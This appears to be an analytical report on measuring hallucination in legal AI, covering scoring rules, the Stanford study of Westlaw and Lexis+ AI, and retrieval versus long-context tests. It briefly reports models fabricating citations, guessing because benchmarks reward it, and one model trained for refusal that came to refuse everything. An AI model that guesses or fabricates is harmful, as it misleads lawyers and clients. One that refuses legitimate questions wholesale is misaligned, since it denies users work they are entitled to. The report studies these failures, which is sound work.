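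Hedging can also make an answer unclear, and guides disagree about how to label hedged answers. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counts a wrong answer given with an admission of uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. *HalluHard* classes a statement of uncertainty about a legal source's content as an abstention, its word for a refusal. A better rule is to record the hedge separately and judge the claim by what the customer would take from it. "The cap probably applies" could lead the customer to accept twelve months' fees, so it is incorrect, though hedged. "The cap may apply" doesn't indicate whether the cap applies, so it is ambiguous.

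The same rule applies to partial answers. "Clause 14.2 caps liability at twelve months' fees" is true, but as a reply to whether liability for a data breach is capped, it implies "yes" and is incorrect. If the system also says that the cap is subject to clause 14.5 and that it could not find that clause, the answer counts as a refusal, though a useful one.

Lastly, the annotator may not know the answer. A junior annotator might be unsure whether a regulator's fine counts as "liability" under clause 14.2, while a specialist in such contracts could tell at once. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), annotators gave each paragraph of a court opinion one of three labels, and could add "low confidence" to any of them. The team then discussed the doubtful paragraphs and voted. Annotators of contract answers could also choose the most likely label, flag it and pass the question to a specialist.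 If the specialist also finds two defensible readings, the document itself is ambiguous.

### When lawyers disagree

Specialists may disagree too. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators with legal training judged whether French courts had applied an article of law without citing it, and disagreed on 339 of 1,015 cases. The paper relates this to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between a legal concept's core of clear cases and its "penumbra" of borderline ones, where it is uncertain whether the concept applies.

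But the law may not explain all of the disagreement. One annotator said yes in 67% of cases and the other in 50%, which means the first said yes in about three-quarters of the disputed cases. The first annotator probably needed less persuading, and a clearer guide might have brought the two closer together. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) cites earlier work that traces disagreement to the annotators, the guidelines and the concepts themselves.

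When annotators disagree, a third person usually decides. In *Mining Legal Arguments*, an arbiter picked one of the labels that the annotators had proposed. This gives a clean dataset, but it doesn't distinguish borderline cases from clear ones. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that annotators can differ because several answers are right, and uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the answers cannot all be right.

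It is better to keep each annotator's label, with a sentence from that annotator explaining it, alongside the final label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) favours datasets in which annotators explained their labels as they chose them over datasets in which other people added the explanations later. The explanations help separate ambiguity in the contract from annotators' mistakes. If two lawyers disagree about the misdirected email and both can point to the wording of clause 14.5, the contract is unclear. If one of them overlooked the clause, that label is a mistake, and keeping it as a legitimate view would add noise.

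### Refusals and true reports of silence

Three responses can look alike but make different claims. "I cannot answer that" makes no claim about the contract, "the passages do not settle this" is a claim about the retrieved text, and "the contract does not settle this" is a claim about the whole agreement. If clause 14.5 settles the question but the retriever missed it, the second response is true and a justified refusal, while the third is false and therefore incorrect.

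Magesh and colleagues make a similar distinction for questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case that does not exist. They count "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct and "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal.

A good test therefore includes questions that the documents cannot answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls these canaries. The researchers gave three commercial retrieval products the same 1,000 documents and asked 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 18 of which the documents did not answer. Over three rounds of testing, one product answered these 18 anyway in 17% of trials, another in 22% and the third in 98%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes the product with the lowest rate, and with only 54 trials per product, its lead over the second could easily be due to chance.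 For the services agreement, a canary might be "What is the fee for early termination?" when the agreement has no such fee.

Refusals can also be unjustified. In pilot runs, a third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product were refusals to answer questions whose answers were in the retrieved text. Annotators should mark every refusal as justified or unjustified, and they need the retrieved passages to do so.

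How a study counts such responses can change which model looks best. Curran and colleagues included No Law responses in the total when they computed hallucination rates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 53%, did slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 56%. But Gemini gave a No Law response 75 times in 300 and Claude only once. Without those responses, Gemini's rate rises to 71% and Claude's stays at 56%. Some of Gemini's 75 may have been right, since some problems may have no written law that applies. But most were probably wrong, because Claude gave only one such response to the same problems.

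### Scoring a hundred answers

Suppose annotators have labelled 100 answers about the services agreement. The rule for the overall label is that any false claim that matters makes an answer incorrect. If there is none, an unresolved ambiguity makes it ambiguous, and if there is no ambiguity either, a missing or wrong source makes it unsupported. The annotators find 70 answers correct and supported, 8 correct but unsupported, 10 incorrect, 7 ambiguous and 5 refused. The failure rate then depends on what counts as a failure:

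| What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answers only | 10% |
| Incorrect and ambiguous answers | 17% |
| Incorrect and unsupported answers | 18% |
| Incorrect, ambiguous and unsupported answers | 25% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 10% figure, and a critic could just as truthfully cite 25%. Counting refusals as failures would raise the higher figure to 30%. Excluding refusals from the total would give a range of 10.5% to 26.3%.

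The Stanford labels would divide the answers in yet another way. If three of the eight unsupported answers cited the wrong clause and five cited nothing, 13 answers would be labeled hallucinated and 10 incomplete. The seven ambiguous answers have no label of their own, so annotators would have to assign them to another category. Publishing all five counts avoids this problem because readers can then apply their own rule.

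### Penalties for wrong answers

Under plain accuracy, a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero, so guessing can raise a system's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way, and argue that this is one reason models still guess instead of refusing. They propose subtracting points for errors, as some school exams do.

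Let a right answer score 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-k$. A system whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - k(1-p)$$

from answering and 0 from refusing. Answering is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$ the system should answer when it is more than 50% confident, with $k = 4$ when it is more than 80% confident, and with $k = 9$ when it is more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold $t$ and set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

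OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and refused 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and refused 52%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and a refusal earns zero, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points.

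The choice of labels matters even more for the 100 answers about the services agreement if each wrong answer loses $k$ points. Take $k = 4$, the value that Do Rosario and colleagues used. If unsupported answers count as right and ambiguous ones score 0, the system earns 78 − 40 = 38 points. If unsupported answers count as wrong, it earns 70 − 72 = −2, and if ambiguous answers also count as wrong, it earns −30. A system that refused every question would score 0, so whether this one does better depends on how the annotators label eight true answers with no source. For their canaries, Do Rosario and colleagues subtracted four points for an answer that the documents did not support, even if it was right.

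One objection is that the rule assumes the system knows how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains and tests models with an equivalent rule, and concedes that the rule provides an incentive but does not teach the model how likely it is to be right. A system that has read clause 14.2 but overlooked the exception may be 95% confident that the cap applies, and no reasonable penalty would make it refuse.

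Stating a penalty may also have little effect on how often models refuse. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated different penalties in the prompt and compared the models' decisions with their stated confidence. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the refusal rate in that test hardly changed with the penalty. It helped to ask a model for its confidence and then apply the threshold, which a developer can do in software. Training models to refuse is also risky. The same paper cites work in which a model rewarded for refusing ended up refusing everything.

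Kalai and colleagues themselves describe right, wrong and "I don't know" as a "false trichotomy". These labels don't cover an answer that is half right or one that asks which kind of liability the customer means. Taranukhin and Shwartz would instead record whether the system should answer, narrow its answer, ask for clarification, warn, correct a premise or refuse, allowing more than one at once. This describes good legal advice more accurately but gives annotators much more to decide.

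The value of $k$ is also partly arbitrary. Ideally it would reflect the harm that a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. They propose that testers choose a value and state it in the question. Do Rosario and colleagues did not state the penalty in their questions, because they wanted to measure how the products behave as sold.

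Finally, a score of 0 treats a refusal as costless. For a customer with a week left to bring a claim, it is not. If each refusal costs $r$ points, answering is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{k-r}{1+k}$$

With $k = 4$ and $r = 1$, the threshold falls from 80% to 60%.

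## Fabrication rates with and without retrieved passages

A fair test of retrieval asks the same model the same questions with and without retrieved passages in the prompt, and changes nothing else. The instructions have to stay the same because a model told to refuse when unsure will probably make fewer false statements with or without passages. Graders need to use the same labels for both sets of answers and count refusals separately, since a system can avoid false answers by answering fewer questions.

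Retrieval would pass this test too easily on the services agreement, because without passages the model can only refuse or guess. The test is more informative for statutes and published judgments, which a model may have learned in training, and researchers have mostly used those. The best-known study, by Magesh and colleagues, falls well short of the standard, but two small studies come closer.

### The Stanford test

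Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal research questions and preregistered them on 22 March 2024. In other words, they put the questions on record before running them, so that they could not later pick the ones that had tripped the tools. (They had already tried one of them, about the standard of review in abortion cases.) The questions fall into four categories:

- 80 are general research questions, such as points of doctrine and practice questions for the bar exam.
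- 70 depend on the jurisdiction or the date, for example because courts disagree or have overruled a case.
- 30 ask for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 rest on a false premise. One asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can face a theft charge for absorbing sunlight on its way to someone's solar panels.

Magesh and colleagues pasted each question into three commercial tools. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research retrieve from large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, retrieves only from guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without retrieval. The researchers tested Westlaw's tool from 23 to 27 May 2024 and the other three systems between 22 March and 22 April. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published their article in April 2025,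 about a year after the tests.

The table uses the Stanford labels, so "incomplete" includes ungrounded answers and "hallucinated" includes misgrounded ones. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
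| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Magesh and colleagues show GPT-4's results in a chart, and the numbers here come from *Trust But Verify*, an AI for Lawyers newsletter post about the study. Some of the other numbers differ by a point between parts of the paper.

### How refusals flatter a tool

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI both hallucinated on 17% of all questions, which is the usual measure. But Ask Practical Law AI gave an accurate or hallucinated answer to only 37% of the questions, or about 75 of them, and 46% of those answers were hallucinated. With so few answers, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, but the share is still close to GPT-4's and more than twice that of Lexis+ AI. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reported the same pattern. A lawyer deciding whether to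 use a tool may care most about the rate across all questions, but needs the rate among answers to judge one the tool has already given.

The argument for retrieval depends on the model refusing to answer when its passages do not settle the question. Ask Practical Law AI refused often, and many of those refusals may have been right, because its library is much narrower than the other two tools' libraries. But if it had refused the right questions, its remaining answers should have been much more reliable than GPT-4's, and they were not.

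The ranking of GPT-4 and Ask Practical Law AI depends on the penalty for hallucinated answers. If an accurate answer scores 1, an incomplete one 0 and a hallucinated one −1, GPT-4 scores 6 points per hundred questions and Ask Practical Law AI scores 3. If a hallucinated answer scores −4 instead, GPT-4 falls to −123 and Ask Practical Law AI to −48. Lexis+ AI, the best of the four systems, then scores −3, slightly below the 0 that a system would score by refusing every question.

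Longer answers explain part of Westlaw's high rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, which left more room for false statements. If Lexis+ AI's answers were also 350 words long, with the same risk of error per word, their error share would rise from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

### Why GPT-4 is a poor baseline

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, compared with between 17% and 33% for the legal tools that use retrieval. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's summary of the study, calls the reduction in errors "a substantial improvement". It may well be, but retrieval may not explain all of it, because the four systems differ in many other ways. The vendors publish little about how their products work, and Magesh and colleagues describe only Westlaw's as apparently running on GPT-4.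 LexisNexis says that every prompt to its tool goes through at least five "checkpoints", which could catch errors regardless of what the retriever returned. The researchers could not switch retrieval off in any of the products and rerun the questions.

GPT-4 also received different instructions. The researchers told it, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", and asked it to cite case law. This was a reasonable way to seek answers as definite as those from the legal tools, but it probably led GPT-4 to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Only 8% of its answers were incomplete. If GPT-4 had been told it could say "I don't know", it might have hallucinated less, and the benefit of retrieval would then have looked smaller.

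The tools may, however, hallucinate less on a lawyer's everyday questions, because Magesh and colleagues designed their question set to probe for hallucinations that persist despite retrieval. They say their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use.

Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 are the closest to a matched pair, since the tool seems to be GPT-4 with retrieval added. The tool's hallucination rate is 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. But among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, 44% of the tool's were hallucinated, compared with 47% of GPT-4's. Most of the ten-point gap therefore comes from the tool giving fewer such answers.

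Magesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. Those rates are an even less suitable baseline because the questions were different. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the Stanford set, which shows how much the rate depends on the questions and the model.

These objections matter less for the question Magesh and colleagues set out to answer, which was whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors' advertising implied. The best tool still gave a false or wrongly sourced answer to about one question in six, which is enough to show that it had not. The study is much weaker evidence of how many errors retrieval removes.

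### The vendors' case

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext objected that Dahn had been talking about the Westlaw product when he said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) explains that Thomson Reuters had denied the researchers' repeated requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company provided access after the first results came out. The tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also gave twice as many accurate answers.

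Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the company had measured about 90% accuracy in its internal tests. The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford set included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

Unusual questions alone do not easily explain a gap between 90% and 42%. If Westlaw's tool had been 90% accurate on the 80 general research questions, which are the closest to everyday use, it would have answered 72 of them accurately. It gave about 85 accurate answers in total, which would leave only about 13 for the other 122 questions, including the false-premise questions, on which Magesh and colleagues found accuracy to be highest.

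The two sides probably also graded differently. Dahn did not define accuracy in his reply, but in a later post he distinguishes answers that are entirely wrong, which he calls "quite rare" in the company's testing, from correct answers that contain one wrong statement or reference. Magesh and colleagues count both kinds as hallucinated. If Thomson Reuters counted only the entirely wrong answers as inaccurate, both figures could be about right. Dahn also reports that most of the lawyers the company asked before the launch wanted the tool immediately, despite occasional errors, though even by his figure about one answer in ten was inaccurate.

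LexisNexis first disputed the study. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said that the company's own analysis suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The company then promoted the study's favourable comparison of Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI in a blog post, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. It added that a new version of Lexis+ AI, with better retrieval, already addressed many of the problems the researchers had found. That may be true, but the post gave no error rate for the new version, so outsiders could not check the claim from the post.

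The strongest reason not to apply the Stanford rates to current products is now that the tests are old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025, both after the tests. It also quotes a commentator who complains that the vendors responded to the study with internal data they have not made public.

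Fabricated text can still reach a court through a recent legal research product. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities, but the court held that this did not excuse the lawyer, who had not verified the output. A careful lawyer would have caught the quotations, and one brief can't provide an error rate.

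### Adding the law to the same model's prompt

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Lawyer LLaMA*, came much closer to a fair test, though with a model that is now very old. They adapted LLaMA, an openly available model, to Chinese law and gave it 37 real questions about marriage, including divorce and inheritance. The model answered each question once on its own and once with three articles of law that a retriever selected. In a separate test, the retriever's top three results included about 81% of the articles that legal professionals considered necessary.

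The annotators looked for two kinds of error among the answers that mentioned an article of law:

| Error | Question only | With three retrieved articles |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an article that does not exist | 64.8% | 25.9% |
| Gives the wrong title or number for a real article | 60.2% | 14.8% |

(The paper's own table labels these rows with the names of two other models, apparently by mistake. The text makes clear which figures belong to retrieval.)

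These large reductions did not come simply from showing the model laws it had never seen. Huang and colleagues had trained the model on Chinese statutes, but in their preliminary experiments it still could not use them correctly, even after going through them repeatedly. It would cite an irrelevant article or replace a legal term with a similar word that had a different legal meaning. When the article was in the prompt, the model could copy its wording and number.

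However, the two errors are the ones that a retrieved article can most directly prevent. An answer could cite the right article, apply it wrongly to a couple's divorce, and pass both checks. The percentages also leave out answers that mentioned no article, and each is based on at most 37 answers. Even with retrieval, about a quarter of the answers that cited any law cited an article that did not exist.

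Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, tested three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus) on 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered under three conditions: with the question only, with worked examples from earlier exams, and with the examples plus the text of relevant statutes, which a person selected instead of a retriever.

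A law school graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent in the 189 answers. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number matched no real source, or if it misquoted a real one. The table gives the number of hallucinated mentions out of all mentions.

| Model | Question only | With worked examples | With examples and law text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 236 of 681 (34.7%) | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
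| GPT-4o | 12 of 103 (11.7%) | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21 of 144 (14.6%) | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

The last two columns are the fair comparison because they differ only in the law text. Between them, o3's rate fell by 8 points, from 30.8% to 22.8%. Comparing the last column with the first would add another 4 points to that drop, but those came from the worked examples. Claude 3 Opus improved most, from 17.6% to 5.1%. GPT-4o's rate fell slightly, but only because it mentioned more laws, and its number of hallucinated mentions rose by one.

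One of the researchers, who had legal training, selected the articles of law by hand with the help of answers that third parties had written to the exam questions. The models therefore received what an expert thought they needed. A real retriever would miss some of those articles and add irrelevant ones, so a working system would probably gain less. For the services agreement, the equivalent would be a lawyer giving the model only clauses 14.2 and 14.5.

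Even with the added text, o3 produced 126 hallucinated mentions in 21 answers, or six per answer. This may be partly because the text contained statutes but no precedents, so a model could receive the right statute and still make up a case. Across all models and conditions, 66.9% of the precedents mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the laws.

Answers with accurate citations could still get low marks. Law professors and other faculty experts marked the essays out of 100. Adding the law text raised the average mark from 30.4 to 37.1 for Claude 3 Opus, but only from 29.4 to 30.5 for o3 and from 16.8 to 17.6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a much lower hallucination rate than o3 but also much lower marks. It mentioned five to eight laws or precedents per answer, while o3 mentioned 26 to 32. The hallucination rate is calculated per mention, so it does not measure what an answer leaves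 out.

The experiment is too small to measure how much a particular model gains. One answer can contain dozens of citations, so a few bad essays could noticeably change a percentage, and the rates depend on a single annotator's judgment. All three models are also well behind current commercial models. Across the two experiments, supplying the law reduced false citations in most cases, sometimes by a lot, but never came close to eliminating them.

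### A trial with law students

Lawyers should not file a model's answer unchanged, so *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured the work that people produced with AI tools. It reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students used Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that spends time reasoning before it answers. Each student completed six assignments, two with each tool and two without AI, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. The assignments resembled a junior lawyer's work, such as a legal memo, a client email and a non-disclosure agreement. The graders did not know which tool, if any, a student had used.

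The early version of the study, from 2025, had 127 participants. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. If every student finished every assignment, that is about one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent AI and one per 23 with o1-preview. The difference favours retrieval, but 14 hallucinations are not many to go on. If the two tools were equally prone to them, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. (The published version seems to be slightly larger. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from the company that now sells Vincent, gives the number of students as 137.)

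The students who worked without AI also made errors that the researchers counted as hallucinations. According to the abstract of the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, they made roughly as many as students using Vincent AI. vLex, which owned the tool at the time, made a stronger claim in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), saying that Vincent AI had produced "even fewer than humans". Because Vincent AI produced only three hallucinations, the abstract's more cautious wording is better. The researchers took no money from vLex or OpenAI, though both companies gave the participants free access.

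Like the comparison with GPT-4, the trial does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent AI and o1-preview differ in other ways, including Vincent AI's ready-made prompts for particular tasks. The low numbers also cannot be compared with the Stanford rates, because the students could correct or discard the tools' output before handing in their work. The results still suggest that someone with legal training can use a retrieval-based tool without adding fabrications to the finished document.

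Fewer hallucinations did not mean better work overall. Both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and by 10% to 28% with o1-preview. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, but o1-preview, which has no retrieval system, did improve it on the assignment to analyse a single supplied document, a court complaint. Of all the tasks in these studies, that one is the closest to the customer's question about the services agreement.

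## Retrieved passages compared with the whole document in the prompt

Instead of retrieving passages, the customer could paste the whole 60,000-token services agreement into the prompt. It would fit easily. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about a million for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. For a single document, retrieval therefore has to do better than both including the whole text and answering closed-book.

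Putting the whole agreement in the prompt ensures that the model gets clause 14.5, which a retriever could miss, and the definition of "Data Breach". But a few retrieved passages are easier to check. Four passages of 512 tokens come to about 1,500 words, which a lawyer can read in minutes, while the whole agreement would take about three hours. The passages also contain fewer irrelevant clauses about money and liability that could mislead the model.

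*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) favours using the whole text when the evidence is spread evenly, and retrieval when the evidence is sparse, provided the retriever finds it. The evidence for the customer's question is sparse, only two clauses and a definition, but the retriever may well find only one of the three.

Retrieval is also cheaper, though caching has narrowed the gap. Providers now let customers store a long text for a short time and have the model reread it at a discount. Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026), in *Inject or Navigate?*, give prices of $3 per million tokens of new input, $3.75 to store text and $0.30 to reread it. With a document of $C$ tokens and $R$ retrieved tokens per question, rereading the stored document is cheaper when

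$$0.30\,C < 3.00\,R, \quad \text{or} \quad C < 10R$$

Their retriever supplied about 9,400 tokens per question, so rereading a stored copy of the whole document would be cheaper for any document under 94,000 tokens. The services agreement is under that limit, but the customer would have to ask about 20 questions to recover the cost of storing it, and the stored copy expires after five minutes without a question. If the retriever supplies only four short passages, retrieval stays cheaper however many questions the customer asks. A single question would cost about 18 cents with the whole agreement and less than one cent with four passages, though neither amount matters much if the answer decides a claim over leaked records.

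### Tests on contracts

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on credit card agreements of 13,000 to 20,000 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, answered 140 questions, most of which required a calculation. One question in the dataset is how much cash someone can withdraw now if they want to repay only $200 in 15 days. The model received either the whole agreement or eight overlapping passages of about 900 tokens each, chosen by a mix of keyword and dense retrieval. The table shows the share of wrong answers under a strict and a loose standard.

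| Numerical error allowed | Wrong with the whole agreement | Wrong with eight passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 24.5% | 27.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 19.9% |

The gap is only about four questions under the strict standard and eight under the loose one, so chance could explain some of it. But the researchers read the answers and found that retrieval did worse mainly because the passages left out conditions, exceptions or related text in other sections. Retrieval was also fairly easy here because eight passages covered between a third and a half of each agreement, whereas they would cover only 12% of the services agreement.

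The model overlooked conditions even when the prompt contained the full agreement. Hiray and colleagues examined 50 of its wrong answers from the main experiment and found that 27 missed a condition, such as a minimum fee or a timing rule. A model can fail to apply text like clause 14.5 even when that text is in the prompt.

Hany and colleagues used six longer and more varied documents from corporate transactions, with 163,000 tokens in all. The researchers work for Syntheia, which sells a system for indexing legal documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question twice, once with all six documents in the prompt and once with ten retrieved sections. A second Claude model compared both answers with a reference answer. Of the 18 questions that the documents could answer, it rated 16 as ties and rated the whole-text answer higher on the other two. Those two questions required several cross-referenced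 clauses, and the researchers suspect that the retriever missed some of them.

The ties are weaker evidence for retrieval than they seem, because two equally wrong answers also count as a tie. The questions may have favored retrieval too. Syntheia's engineers drafted them with the help of a Claude model, and the lawyer who reviewed them said they read as if the asker already knew what the documents contained.

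In four earlier runs, the researchers had used 15 questions that the lawyer wrote without assuming that an answer existed, as a customer might. The judge preferred the whole-text answer on five to eight of the 15 and the retrieval answer on one or two. These results are rough, because the developers were still adjusting the system and the judge had no reference answers, but they suggest that retrieval does worse on questions from people who have not read the contract.

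Neither test measured how often the model fabricated answers, though Hany and colleagues included two questions that the documents could not answer. The model declined both when it had the whole text, and the judge called both comparisons ties, so the model probably declined with the retrieved sections too. Neither test used statutes or judgments. General tests give conflicting results. On novels that fit within each model's limit, *SagaScale* (2026) found that the whole text beat a single round of retrieval by 10.9% on average. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which retrieved passages beat the full document when the system put them back in their original order. In the services agreement, that order would at least place the exception after the rule it qualifies.

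### How accuracy falls as prompts grow

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models handle longer prompts on two artificial tasks. In the lookup task, the model must find the value paired with a given key in a list of random pairs. In the ranking task, it must find the number with a given rank in a long list, such as the second smallest. The table shows the share of correct answers.

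| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-4o, lookup | GPT-4o, ranking | Llama 3.1 70B, lookup | Llama 3.1 70B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 67% | 100% | 63% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 52% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 54% | 91% | 39% |
| 128,000 | 100% | 33% | 15% | 9% |

On texts about as long as the services agreement, both models could still look up nearly everything, but they were noticeably worse at ranking than on shorter texts. Finding clause 14.2 is like the lookup task, while checking that no other clause lifts the cap is more like ranking because it depends on the whole text. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

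Retrieval improved scores on lookup but mostly lowered them on questions about prose. At 128,000 tokens, keyword retrieval raised Llama's lookup score from 15% to 81%. On open questions about long texts, Llama's score fell from 0.56 with the whole text to 0.38 with dense retrieval and 0.14 with keyword retrieval.

Adding more retrieved passages can also lower answer quality. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) tested a small model, Ministral-8B, on questions about Wikipedia. The model was told to answer only from the passages and to write "NONE" if they were insufficient. Answer quality held steady up to about 2,500 tokens of passages and was 4% to 5% lower at 10,000. The share of refusals fell from about 30% at 500 tokens to 11% at 10,000.

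Some of that drop in refusals is welcome, since adding passages makes it more likely that the answer is among them. But exact matches with the reference answers peaked at about 2,500 tokens. If refusals kept falling beyond that point, the extra answers were probably often wrong. A customer who supplies the whole agreement may likewise get fewer refusals but no more correct answers.

### Reading every part separately

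A system can also have a model read every part of the document in turn and then combine the results. Nothing goes unread, and no single prompt is long. Xu and colleagues call the model that reads a part a worker and the model that combines the workers' notes a manager. They divide the possible losses into three. If $\rho$ is the share of the ideal score that survives a stage, then

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{aggregator}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

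If each stage kept 90% of the score, for example, the system would keep about 73%. In the services agreement, the three losses could arise like this:

- Task noise is what even perfect notes would lose. If workers may reply only "capped", "not capped" or "not stated", the worker with clause 14.2 has no way to report that the cap is subject to another clause.
- Model noise comes from workers' mistakes. A worker who may quote freely could still leave out "subject to clause 14.5".
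- Aggregator noise comes from the manager. It could receive both clauses and still let the cap override the exception.

Xu and colleagues inferred the three losses from how scores changed with the size of the parts, because they could not measure the losses directly. GPT-4o mini got 11% of the ranking questions right with 128,000 tokens in one prompt and 55% with parts of 4,000 tokens. Splitting did not help models identify an unnamed speaker from a long script, because the clues were in exchanges throughout the text. Llama scored 18% with the whole script and 4% with the smallest parts.

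They also prove that splitting a document must work better than using a single prompt beyond some length, but the proof assumes that losses in a single prompt grow faster than in proportion to its length, while losses from splitting do not. GPT-4o's perfect lookup scores show that this assumption does not hold for every task at the lengths they tested. The proof also does not give the length beyond which splitting a contract would be better.

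*LLMs for LLMs* applies a similar idea to 510 American commercial contracts. The researchers had Qwen-2, a small open model, answer 41 questions about each contract by reading every passage. It had to quote the relevant text or reply "Does not exist". Software then chose one answer per question, favouring passages from the part of a contract where such clauses usually appear and answers that differed from the rest. (Most passages do not contain the clause, so wrong answers tend to be numerous and alike.)

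The study mainly examined the wording of the prompt. By an automatic measure, 32% of answers were correct with a simple prompt and 36% with a more detailed one. When the passages overlapped, the share fell to 27% with the simple prompt and rose to 52% with the detailed one. The researchers considered the measure too coarse for short answers.

People therefore judged the answers from Qwen-2 and DeBERTa, an older model that can only select text. On 102 contracts, Qwen-2 gave 250 more correct answers. Excluding cases where the right answer was that no such clause existed, it led by 34. Most of the gain came from recognising that a clause was absent, which is useful in a system that should not invent clauses. But the study did not count invented clauses, or compare the method with retrieval or with putting the whole contract in one prompt.

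The method is also weak on the customer's question because it picks an answer from only one passage. It could return clause 14.2 or clause 14.5 but, unlike a manager model, could not combine them.

### Letting the model search the document

A model can also search a document for a word, read around each match and search again, much as a lawyer does. Belcak and colleagues stored long texts as files and gave models commands to search them and read up to 8,000 characters at a time. They compared this with putting the full text in the prompt.

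On LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts of many kinds, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% by searching and 68.0% with the full text. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 72.6% by searching and 70.8% with the full text. On LOONG, whose questions draw on several financial reports, legal cases or academic papers at once, both models did better by searching at every setting. The researchers did not report separate results for the legal cases.

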